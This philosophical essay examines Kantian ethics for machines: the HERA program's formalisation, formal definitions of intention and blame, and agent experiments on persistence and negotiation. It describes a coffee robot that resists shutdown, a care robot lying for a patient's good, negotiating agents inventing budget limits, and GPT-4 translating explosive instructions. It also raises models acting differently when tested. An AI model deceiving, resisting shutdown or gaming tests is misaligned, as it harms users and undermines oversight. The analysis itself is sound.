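Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and Reading 2 is closer to what some expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to the modeller. Reading 2 is very broad because it counts every event that would not have happened without the action, however many steps later, even though its definition refers to "direct" consequences.

Both readings permit the bystander to do nothing, as Lindner and Bentzen also point out. HERA treats refraining as a separate action that appears in no equation and therefore causes nothing. So when Bob walks past Alice while she is drowning, the program does not count this as using her and permits him to walk on. In Olson's logic, by contrast, omissions can be causes.

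To deal with such cases, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob then has to rescue Alice. But this turns Kant's duty to help, which leaves people some latitude, into a duty to maximise. It also considers only how many people benefit, not how much. If Bob could use the same minute to give balloons to two children, he would have to do that instead. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to prevent harm to as many people as possible, which would favour Alice, but someone would then have to decide which condition takes priority.

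### How goals change the verdict

In another of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. The equations are:

alice_happy := give_flowers

celia_happy := alice_happy

Suppose Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. Alice's happiness affects Alice and causes Celia's, so Bob treats Alice as a means. None of his goals benefits her, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the program forbids the gift on both readings. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program permits the gift, although the flowers and everyone's happiness are unchanged. Lindner and Bentzen note that utilitarianism and the principle of double effect would permit the gift in either case.

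This result is attractive because many people would feel a little used if they learned why Bob had brought the flowers.

But the program's verdict depends on which effects the modeller lists as goals. In Lindner and Bentzen's version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and his goal is to keep the money forever. That goal affects Alice negatively, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the program forbids the loan. Now suppose Alice enjoys being asked for help, and Bob wants both to give her that pleasure and to have money for a trip. A modeller could list those as his two goals and Alice's loss as a separate consequence. One goal now benefits Alice and neither harms her, so the program permits Bob to cheat her. His wish to please her makes it easier for him to pass the test.

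### Affected people and people who can refuse

The case of the unwilling patient is a fair test of the program, and the paper contains nearly everything needed to run the test. To show that a person may harm himself for a good enough purpose, Lindner and Bentzen model Bob having his leg amputated to survive. The program permits the amputation because, although it affects Bob negatively, its goal is his survival, which affects him positively.

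If a surgeon amputates Bob's leg while he shouts at her to stop, the entries for Bob can stay the same, and the program still permits the operation. A modeller could add a variable for his refusal, but the definitions would not use it. The modeller could also mark survival against his will as a bad effect on Bob. The program would then forbid the operation, but only because the modeller had already decided that his refusal matters more than the leg.

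In a case from an earlier paper by Lindner and colleagues, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because his false belief, which is bad, is the means to a good result. Under the 2018 definitions, Mr Smith is a means, but he is also an end, because his health is the robot's only goal and it benefits him. The program therefore permits a lie for the listener's own good, even though it is named after a principle from Kant, who is notorious for how strictly he condemned lying.

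The same definitions are too strict about honest dealings. A passenger who pays her taxi driver the agreed fare, but doesn't care whether he earns anything, treats him as a means and has no goal that benefits him, so the program classifies the ride as impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen accept this result and say that the driver's earnings have to be among her goals. They add that someone defending himself against a murderer must even aim to keep the murderer out of jail. On the more usual view of the taxi case, the driver's free agreement is enough to make the ride permissible.

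These mistakes arise because the program uses benefit where Kantians usually appeal to consent, and people often refuse benefits or agree to things that aren't done for their benefit. Other statements of the principle mention consent. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), for example, includes a deontological code under which nobody may use a person merely as a means to others' welfare, and each individual's body, labour and agency are "inviolable without consent". A designer could add a consent variable to HERA and require it to be true whenever an action treats somebody as a means. This would fix the surgeon and taxi cases but not the false promise, since Alice does agree to lend the money. To handle that case, the model would also need to record what she believes she is agreeing to.

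Respect is harder to add to the program. A patient who refuses an operation is exercising his capacity to set his own ends, which Kant called "humanity". The program records only whether things go well or badly for him. Lindner and Bentzen encounter this problem with Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents. The man, Bob, could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy. Both lives benefit him, so the program can't distinguish them, and Lindner and Bentzen say it is unclear to them what the advancement of humanity could be beyond happiness.

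### Is "affected" too subjective?

Olson complains that the program rests moral evaluation on "an informal and subjective notion of affect". The definitions are formal, so the complaint must be about the entries, which the modeller fills in without any rule.

Small differences in those entries can reverse a verdict. In another of Lindner and colleagues' cases, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. He will drown whatever they do. If the modeller records only that his death affects him, the Kantian program permits the crew to throw him overboard on both readings, because he would have died anyway and so throwing him isn't a but-for cause of his death. If she records that being thrown affects him, both readings forbid it. Lindner and Bentzen admit that their simple notion of cause can't handle some cases with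 two sufficient causes, such as shooting a man who is already dying of poison. They could adopt a better one, but the modeller would still have to decide which events affect someone negatively.

A defender can reply that Olson also depends on human judgment to describe the maxims. In HERA, the questionable step is at least written down as a list of names and signs, which a critic can read and correct. This reply seems right but incomplete, because Olson tries to supply only non-moral facts, such as when people believe promises. Whether a lie harms someone who never finds out, however, is often a moral question.

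The defender might also propose that the robot learn the entries from people's reactions. Lindner and colleagues describe a method for learning what people value. Their robot starts by giving a probability of 25 per cent to each of the four combinations in which cakes and deaths are good or bad. It assumes that people praise a good thing with a probability of 80 per cent and a bad thing with a probability of 20 per cent, and that they condemn a bad thing with a probability of 80 per cent and a good thing with a probability of 20 per cent. After it sees one person praise a cake and another condemn a death, it gives a probability of 64 per cent to the combination in which cakes are good and deaths are bad. A programmer could adapt this method to learn how events affect particular people. But Alice can't complain about a deception she hasn't noticed, so the robot might learn that undetected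 lies are harmless.

### What others have built on it, and why the robot runs the test

Later work on HERA has mostly made its verdicts easier to examine. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney added a way to explain them. The program searches for the smallest sets of facts that would guarantee a verdict, and for facts without which the verdict would have been different. For example, it can explain that a bystander may leave the lever alone because refraining doesn't cause the death, without reproducing the whole formula. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that the verdict depends on how somebody models the situation as well as on the principle. Such an explanation can therefore help a user see which entry in the model to dispute, but it can't include facts that nobody entered.

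HERA is also used in teaching. The University of Edinburgh's course slides, *Machine Ethics*, use the flowers as a worked example and ask students to program the false promise themselves. Development of the Python version seems to have slowed, since piwheels' *ethics* page lists no releases of the package after October 2019.

The Edinburgh slides list seven principles in the library, including Kant's, the utilitarian principle and a rule against doing any harm. A programmer picks one, loads a model and asks for a verdict. Picking a different principle can change the verdict on the same situation. Lindner and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets designers give robots different moral personalities.

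A designer could build a Kantian robot by choosing Kant's principle and blocking every action that fails it. The robot would then refuse to give Alice the flowers for Celia's sake, however happy that would make Celia. But its model would contain no reason for using Kant's principle instead of one of the other six. The goals in a causal agency model are consequences of the action being tested, such as Celia's happiness, and the programmer specifies which test to run in code outside the model.

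## Does the machine intend what it does? Definitions and experiments

Olson's logic needs a maxim that includes a purpose, and Lindner and Bentzen's program needs a list of goals. If the agent is a BDI program, an engineer can copy both from its stored records. A trained language model keeps no such records. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model's output suits the people training it, and none of those settings is labelled as a goal. Anyone who wants to know whether the model misled a customer on purpose has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

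Courts have always had to infer people's intentions indirectly. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off", so they would have to go by what the man did and said and by the circumstances. Ashton thinks algorithms have an advantage here because experts can look inside them. Experts can do this with a BDI program, but Ashton also notes that some systems trained by trial and error never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so there may be no forecast to find.

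One of Ashton's cases is the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss program that bought objects at random from hidden online markets for an art exhibition. Its purchases included some ecstasy tablets. The local prosecutor at first wanted to press charges, but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or swallow the tablets. Lagioia and Sartor, whose analysis Ashton reports, concluded that a program can carry out the outward part of a crime and that a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program could have the mental part too. The shopper picked at random, so it had no aim of buying drugs. A BDI program with "obtain ecstasy" among its stored intentions would have that aim, and an inspector could find it by reading those intentions.

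This only helps with systems built in the BDI style. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) points out that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. A designer can use them to write intentions into a program, but not to find intentions in a system that nobody wrote them into. That requires a definition that doesn't depend on how the agent was made.

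### Would the agent have acted anyway?

A man rings his sister's doorbell and sets the dog barking. He would still have rung if the dog had already been barking, but not if his sister had already been standing in the open doorway. It seems natural to conclude that he meant to bring her to the door but not to make the dog bark.

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. It starts from the agent's own view of things, which consists of probabilities for how the world might be and how it might work, and a utility for each way things could turn out. It also assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, EU. An agent who does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if there is a set O′, containing O, such that:

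EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would have left it), for some alternative a′

and no smaller part of O′ would be enough to make this true. In words, once O′ is settled in advance, the agent has no reason left to prefer a.

An example from the paper shows why the condition about smaller parts is needed. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and he ignores the risk of prison. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if only Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

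Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to him, so planting the bomb brings him 100. If only one of Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would bring him 50, so he would still plant it. Testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would also bring him 100, and he would have no reason to plant it. The smallest set of deaths that removes his reason contains both, so he intends both.

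An agent can intend to affect something without intending what happens. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, she didn't intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome is the best one the agent thought the action might produce. They admit that for long shots, such as buying a lottery ticket, people would more naturally say "hope" than "intend".

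The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. In another of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes, save only George and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim comes to 8.5 and saving George comes to 9, so he saves George. If the modeller compares this only with doing nothing, the man intended to save George but not to keep his shoes clean, because doing nothing would also have kept them clean. If she also compares it with saving Tom and Jim, he intended to keep his shoes clean as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice among the alternatives. This makes sense, but it means that somebody needs a moral opinion before working out what the agent intended.

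What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables in the model. In a version of the trolley problem called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops short of the five people only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for somebody who can't imagine the man surviving the collision.

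### A number for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. They first measure how much more likely the action a made some harm than an alternative a′ would have:

δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more, writing c for cost:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

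The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of this across all alternatives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes the cost count less as an excuse.

Suppose that six people will die if a bystander leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. He leaves it alone. For each of the five deaths δ is 0, because he could not have made them less likely. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is his degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever would not have harmed him, as in the paper's version of the case. If the lever is hot and the burns count as a cost of 2, his blameworthiness falls to 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64 with N = 10, or to 0.784 with N = 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the size of this reduction is somewhat subjective.

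The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe that he is unlikely to hit anybody, and a doctor may believe that a drug is safe because she was too lazy to read its warning. The paper recommends using the probabilities the doctor would have had if she had read the warning. We could do the same for a robot that never consulted a warning in its database.

The formula gives an odd answer when the harm would have happened anyway. Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead, and the calculation gives this a probability of 1. Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is then 0, although he meant to kill Smith and did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody can be certain of such a thing in real life. But most people would surely still blame Jones, even if Black had been certain to persuade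 him.

The case is less far-fetched with software. A company might run a thousand copies of one program, any of which would have sent the same fraudulent email, so no single copy made a difference. The paper discusses a similar problem in which fishermen all overfish because each expects the others to. It proposes treating the whole fleet as one agent, which could have acted differently, but leaves open how to divide the blame.

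The formula doesn't include intention. In the ordinary trolley case, it gives a bystander who diverts the trolley from five people to one a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the one death, although he didn't intend it and most people think he acted reasonably. The formula also doesn't test whether the agent is the kind of thing that can deserve blame, so with suitable probabilities and costs, it would assign a degree of blameworthiness to a thermostat that let a greenhouse freeze.

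### Moving the coin

Ward and colleagues keep the main idea of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but object to the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. They imagine an app that recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. The best result for the app is that the user falls asleep with a video playing, but the app can't make that happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition clearly gets this example backwards, because it implies that the app intends the user to watch only when he has fallen asleep, and not when the app has kept him watching with something addictive.

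By Ward and colleagues' own definition, roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't have lit the fire if he could have had the money without it, but he would have lit it even if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, and excludes outcomes that the agent doesn't believe it can influence.

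An agent also intends the steps towards its goal. In another example, a robot has to fetch coffee. It must find beans, work the machine and resist if somebody tries to switch it off first. If the robot carries out this plan, it intends each step, because it would have skipped any step that was going to happen anyway. This includes the resistance, even if nobody told it to resist.

To apply this definition directly, an observer would need to know the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version. The observer fixes an outcome in advance, and if the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always finds the best policy and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems don't fully meet these conditions, so the behavioural test can give evidence of intention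 but can't prove it.

They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the far right end of the level, so an observer can't tell whether a program is trying to get the coin or to reach the end. Other researchers had trained a program on such levels and then put the coin directly in front of the character. The program still went to the end of the level, so the coin alone hadn't been a sufficient reason for going there. Another program had trained on levels with the coin in many places. When the coin was directly in front of the character, this program no longer went to the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

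Kant's shopkeeper presents the same problem for as long as honesty pays, because nothing has yet moved the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help, since it changed its advice once help was certain.

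In another test they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when he suggested a banana but kept hinting when he suggested an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop hinting at the mention of just any fruit. The heart attack test has no such control. If GPT-4 had also recommended aspirin to a user whose sister was on her way, its response to the ambulance would be weaker evidence of intention. The paper prints only one conversation for each condition, so the tests don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves like this.

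Ward and colleagues discuss a result that is awkward for the behavioural test. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the test it had intended to teach him to make explosives. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, or it may have recognised this but prioritised being helpful until the mention of C-4 made it cautious.

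In either case, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome. An experimenter can move a coin without giving the program any other information, but she can usually guarantee something to a language model only by saying so, and her wording may affect the answer.

### Harm that the agent foresees but doesn't want

Bob's defence that he only wanted the insurance money and was sorry about the car would be weak in court. In legal terms, he had direct intent towards the money and oblique intent towards the car, which he was nearly certain he would destroy but didn't aim to destroy. In England, oblique intent can be enough for murder. Under the standard jury direction, from the case *Woollin*, jurors may find intent only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, classes such a person as acting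 "knowingly", one level below acting "purposely".

Ashton tries to define intent for algorithms in a way that follows this law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result needn't be likely, since an assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit still intended to hit the target. Ashton also counts the means necessary to achieve an aim as directly intended. In 1960, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his ultimate purpose was to expose corruption.

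To obliquely intend a side effect, an agent must directly intend something else and regard the side effect as almost certain, either given its action or given that its plan succeeds. The second alternative covers plans that may fail, such as planting an unreliable bomb. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a plane's owner who can either go shopping or plant a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him, a day's shopping is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth some negative amount, k. If the bomb always works, planting it brings him 100 + k. If he were going to get the payout anyway, he would go shopping, which would bring him 101, so the payout is his reason for planting the bomb. If the passengers were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, because shopping would bring him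 only 1 + k. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he therefore doesn't intend their deaths.

Now suppose that the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, but that if it does, everyone on board will die and the insurer will pay.

P(deaths, given the bomb) = 0.015

P(deaths, given the bomb and a payout) = 0.015 / 0.015 = 1

The deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the bomber's plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends them. Without this part of the definition, a bomber could avoid a finding of intent by using a less reliable bomb.

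Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad, though. Even if nobody can show that the agent aimed at a result, the result counts as directly intended if some other action was foreseeably less likely to cause it. Ashton argues that courts reason this way about somebody who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But nearly everything people do has a safer alternative. A driver knows that any trip carries a small risk of hitting a pedestrian and that she could have stayed at home, so by this clause she directly intends to hit one. The plane's owner could also have done something safer, so he directly intends the passengers' deaths, and there is no need for a separate category of oblique intent. Ashton could replace the clause with Ward and colleagues' test, which would clear the driver because an accident is no part of her reason for driving.

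Direct and oblique intent both depend on the agent's own forecasts, so a robot with bad forecasts could do great harm without intending any of it in either sense. Ashton mentions that an algorithm might misjudge likelihoods in such a way that it lacks direct intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame is less vulnerable to this problem because it can use the probabilities the robot should have assigned.

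### Fifty obstructed tasks and a hundred negotiations

In *The Phantom Agent*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay look for intention in a way closer to what a court would do. Judges and juries often infer purpose from persistence, since somebody who keeps trying after several setbacks is unlikely to be acting by accident. Gervais and Nay report two experiments on whether AI agents show the same signs. They use the results to argue that the law can treat a machine's conduct as intentional while holding people responsible for it.

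In one experiment, an agent had to build a small web server that checks who is asking before it answers a request. The experimenters sabotaged the work by leaving out software the agent needed, denying it permission to use files, occupying the network port with another program, and corrupting its configuration halfway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures at random, and logged the agent's actions and written reasoning. They recorded how many approaches it tried, how often it succeeded, how long it kept going, how often it mentioned earlier failures, and whether it switched to a different goal.

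The agent never switched to building something easier. In some trials it gave up, but it explained what was blocking it. It hardly ever repeated a command that had just failed, and usually tried another method. Some of the trials counted as failures produced complete code that couldn't run only because of the sabotage. Oddly, the agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were active. Gervais and Nay attribute this to small repairs being hopeless in those trials, so the agent started again with a different design, sometimes in another programming language.

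The agent switched goals in none of the 50 trials, but it could still do so occasionally. If it changed its goal in 6 per cent of such tasks, the chance of seeing no change in 50 independent trials would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent, so the result makes a rate much above 6 per cent unlikely but is compatible with any lower rate. A company that gave the agent ten thousand tasks a day could still see several hundred changes of goal daily.

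It is also hard to know how far the result generalises. Gervais and Nay don't name the model they tested or give the success rates, so readers can't judge how large the surprising advantage of the worst conditions was. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran most of the experiment and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human guidance. The agent had only one instruction and, as far as the design shows, no incentive to depart from it. A stricter test would have included an easier alternative task that looked almost as good.

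Persistence also differs from the evidence Ward and colleagues look for. To apply their test, the experimenters would have had to give the agent a working server halfway through. If it had then stopped building, that would be good evidence that its goal was a working server, but if it had carried on, it might only have been completing the kind of text that usually follows such an instruction.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or advice on tactics. In 100 sessions with varying starting conditions, they always reached agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and included terms nobody had suggested to them.

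The agents also misled each other. They opened with extreme offers, invented budget limits, and claimed cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. An extreme opening offer is ordinary haggling, but an invented budget limit is a false statement that works only if the other side believes it, much like the false promise in Kant's example. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so a designer who wants honest software can't rely on leaving dishonesty out of the instructions.

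It is less clear whether the agents *intended* to deceive. They may have been trying to make the other side believe in the limit, or they may have been imitating how people write when they negotiate. An experimenter could investigate this by letting the buyer know that the seller already believed in a limit. If the buyer then stopped mentioning one, it had probably been trying to create that belief. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the buyer would have intended the belief as a step towards a lower price.

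### From purpose to motive

Even if the server experiment did show a purpose, it wouldn't show a moral motive, because persistence is as much a sign of a bad purpose as of a good one. A burglar who finds the front door locked and tries the kitchen window, then the cellar, is as persistent and inventive as a firefighter looking for a way in.

Someone with a moral motive also has to stop sometimes. One of the injected failures was a file the assistant lacked permission to access. The cause may be a mistake in the settings, which a good assistant would work around, or somebody may have decided to keep the assistant out. A Kantian robot would have to find out which, and if the restriction was deliberate, either look for a legitimate way to finish the job or abandon it. None of the experiment's measures distinguishes respect for a refusal from a lack of persistence.

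Ward and colleagues' test can get somewhat closer to identifying a motive. Suppose Kant's shopkeeper could overcharge a child without any risk to his trade. If overcharging is now just as good for him, he was honest in order to protect his trade. If he still charges the fair price, he had some other reason. An inspector could test a robot the same way, by arranging cases in which it would lose nothing by being dishonest. She could repeat the test for praise, its owner's approval, and any other reward she could think of.

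But the test can only rule out reasons one at a time. It identifies outcomes the agent acts to bring about, and duty isn't an outcome. Suppose the inspector finds that the shopkeeper aims for the child to pay a fair price. He may have that aim because cheating is wrong or because he is fond of children, and she can't learn which by holding the outcome fixed.

She could ask the robot for its reasons. In another test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 again had to get the user to say "banana", but this time it was told that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and it was asked to write out its "internal reasoning". It wrote that it needed "monkey" first, gave hints until the user said it, and then moved on to "banana". The reason it gave agrees with what it did. But the model wrote this reasoning on request. People approve of sentences about being honest out of duty, so a model might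 write them for that reason.

It is better to treat the model's stated reason as a prediction to test. Suppose a shop's chatbot refuses a customer a refund and gives his lost receipt as the reason. An inspector can rerun the conversation with the receipt attached and everything else unchanged. If the chatbot still refuses and gives a new reason, the missing receipt was probably not the reason for the first refusal, or at least not the only one. This testing is slow, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently with real customers.

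The inspector would also have to consider situations that haven't arisen yet. Ashton defines ulterior intent as a present commitment to do something intentionally if a certain situation comes about. A program that no longer learns may have such a commitment from the day its owner switches it on. If it would deceive a customer whenever a sale was about to fall through, it already has the ulterior intent to deceive, even if every sale so far has gone well. With a small BDI program, an engineer can sometimes use software to check every state the program could reach for such a commitment. A language model can receive far more messages than anyone could check, so its inspector has to choose a sample, which may not include messages from customers who are about to walk away.

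## Could the good will be the robot's own? Tonkens's challenge

Suppose an inspector has tested a shop's chatbot for months and is convinced that it tells customers the truth because lying is wrong. A sceptic could accept her findings and still give the chatbot no credit. Engineers chose the principle and trained the chatbot until it complied, so the sceptic would say that any good will belongs to the engineers.

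In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens put a related challenge to machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that behave ethically. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, quotes much of the argument before answering it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A Kantian moral agent is rational and free, and a free agent is able to act wrongly.
2. Machine ethicists want machines that are unable to act wrongly.
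3. So the machines they want would not be Kantian moral agents.
4. If engineers did build a rational and free machine, they would build it to serve people, and so would treat it merely as a means.
5. Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating any rational being merely as a means.
6. A rational and free machine would also deserve rights and a status like ours, which machine ethicists don't want to grant.
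7. So machine ethicists will either fail to build a Kantian agent or violate Kant's ethics by building one.

Tonkens concluded that they should look for another ethical theory to build into their machines.

Someone who only wants a well-behaved robot can accept line 3 and stop there. Powers thinks machine ethics should be concerned with whether a machine's acts are equivalent to right human acts. White points out that if engineers fail to build an autonomous agent, they are left with a machine that needs human direction, and people can deal with its ethical problems on that basis. The argument is therefore a problem only for those who want the robot's goodness to be its own.

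### Must a free agent be able to do wrong?

Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) report in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* that Tonkens defends premise 1 by arguing that doing one's duty is an achievement partly because one could have done otherwise. A turnstile that never lets anyone through without a ticket isn't scrupulous, because it can't do otherwise.

But Kant described a will that is free and cannot go wrong, which he called a holy will. God is his main example. Dieter Schönecker discusses it in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022). Nothing tempts a holy will, so it always wills what is good. It has no duties, because it makes sense to say "you ought" only to someone who might do otherwise. Humans have duties because they can do wrong, but on Kant's account their freedom is their ability to determine themselves by reason.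 In the same volume, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker maintain that a robot with a holy will would lack autonomy. Yet Kant himself describes a holy will as one whose maxims "necessarily harmonize with the laws of autonomy".

Premise 1 should therefore take into account why a machine can't do wrong. A woman who can't bring herself to cheat a child is no less free, but a cash register that stops its operator from changing a price is only carrying out the shop owner's decision. Tonkens's example of a military robot that "could not withhold gunfire" once it had sound orders is like the cash register, because the robot fires on its commander's authority and not on any principle it holds.

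Schönecker accepts that a being with a holy will can't act from duty in the strict sense, since it has no contrary wishes for duty to overrule. The same would be true of a robot without contrary aims. It might refuse to lie because lying is wrong and still not act "from duty". This seems a small loss, and it would be perverse to give the robot a wish to lie just so it could resist that wish.

Premise 2 describes what machine ethicists aim for more than what they do. Tonkens wrote that the goal of machine ethics was "an ethical robot, not one who sometimes acts ethically". Powers compared the people who build such machines to new parents, who muddle through and learn from experience. White replies that good parents don't muddle through when they have planned the child, and that some of these machines are weapons. Still, muddling through is closer to how engineers work, since they usually settle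 for a tolerable failure rate.

### Building somebody to serve

The formula of humanity would apply even to an imperfect robot if it were rational and free. Tonkens thinks its makers would violate the formula because they would be making it for their own purposes. But, as with the taxi driver, it matters whether they would be treating the robot merely as a means. A couple may have a daughter partly because they want someone to take over the farm. They wrong her if they never let her consider anything else, but not if they would help her train as a dentist.

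By the same reasoning, a company could build a robot to nurse patients without wronging it, provided that the robot could refuse the work and do something else. Few hospitals would pay for such a robot, and Tonkens is probably right about how companies would treat a free machine. But the treatment would be what wrongs the machine, and a company could in principle avoid it.

White denies that engineers violate the categorical imperative by making such agents, and even argues that it requires us to make them. He traces "autonomous" back to Greek cities that lived under their own laws, and "person" to a character in a play. On his account, people are persons because they take part in a common life, and a properly built robot could take part too. It would then have rights necessarily, not through anyone's generosity. Tonkens had asked for a reason to grant machines rights, and this account gives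 one, but it makes personhood depend too much on taking part. Kant would not have let anyone use a hermit, who takes no part in common life, merely as a means. A duty to respect rational beings also doesn't imply a duty to produce more of them, since a couple who decide not to have children wrong nobody.

Premise 6 is a weak reason against granting robots rights. It describes what machine ethicists want, and people who hope to profit from a being's work are poor judges of what it deserves. Benossi and Bernecker explain that if robots had rights, their owners could no longer simply assign them to jobs too dull, dirty or dangerous for people, or make one sacrifice itself for a human in an emergency.

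Benossi and Bernecker also argue that we may prevent robots from ever becoming moral agents. Everyone could adopt that policy without contradiction, and it disrespects no rational being, because a robot lacks even the potential for reason. Doing the same to a child would be wrong, because a child has that potential. The argument works well enough for ordinary robots, but it wouldn't apply if a company noticed a robot starting to reason about its own principles and retrained it to stop.

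### Objections that would exclude any machine

Many Kantians think that nobody can build a Kantian robot, so nobody will have to decide how to treat one. Schönecker argues that moral obligation presupposes that natural causes don't determine what the agent does. The laws of physics determine what a computer does, so a computer isn't free. A quantum computer, whose behaviour is partly a matter of chance, wouldn't be free either, because freedom for Kant means determining oneself by a law, and chance is lawless. Manna and Nath (2021) argue similarly in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system is deterministic and cannot go beyond its initial programming.

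But Kant held that earlier events also determine every human action, when we consider it as an event in nature. The same action can be free when we consider the agent as a member of the noumenal world, his term for a world beyond appearances. So a complete wiring diagram can't disprove a robot's freedom, any more than a complete account of someone's brain would disprove hers.

A Kantian could reply that each of us is aware of being subject to the moral law, and that this awareness is our evidence of freedom. But each person has this evidence only about herself. She assumes that other people are free because they resemble her, and it is unclear how closely a robot would have to resemble her to justify the same assumption. Kantians can use the objection to exclude every machine only if they can explain why it doesn't also exclude humans. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with natural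 causes will reject the objection from the start, and courts may never need to settle the question, since they hold companies liable without asking whether a company has free will.

Manna and Nath also argue that the categorical imperative stops being categorical once a programmer encodes it, because a program consists of if-then rules that serve a goal, usually the user's happiness. This confuses two uses of "if". "If a customer asks about the price, tell the truth" is an if-then rule, but it applies whatever anybody wants. Only a rule such as "If you want customers to come back, tell the truth" is hypothetical in Kant's sense. A programmer can write either kind. Manna and Nath are more convincing when they say that the machine follows even a categorical rule only because a programmer put it there.

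Benossi and Bernecker develop this last point. On their account, a moral agent is autonomous, meaning it is subject only to laws it gives itself. Kant wrote that without autonomy we would be like automata, with "an alien hand" directing everything we do. Benossi and Bernecker think a robot's principles come from such a hand, whether programmers write them in or the robot learns them from data.

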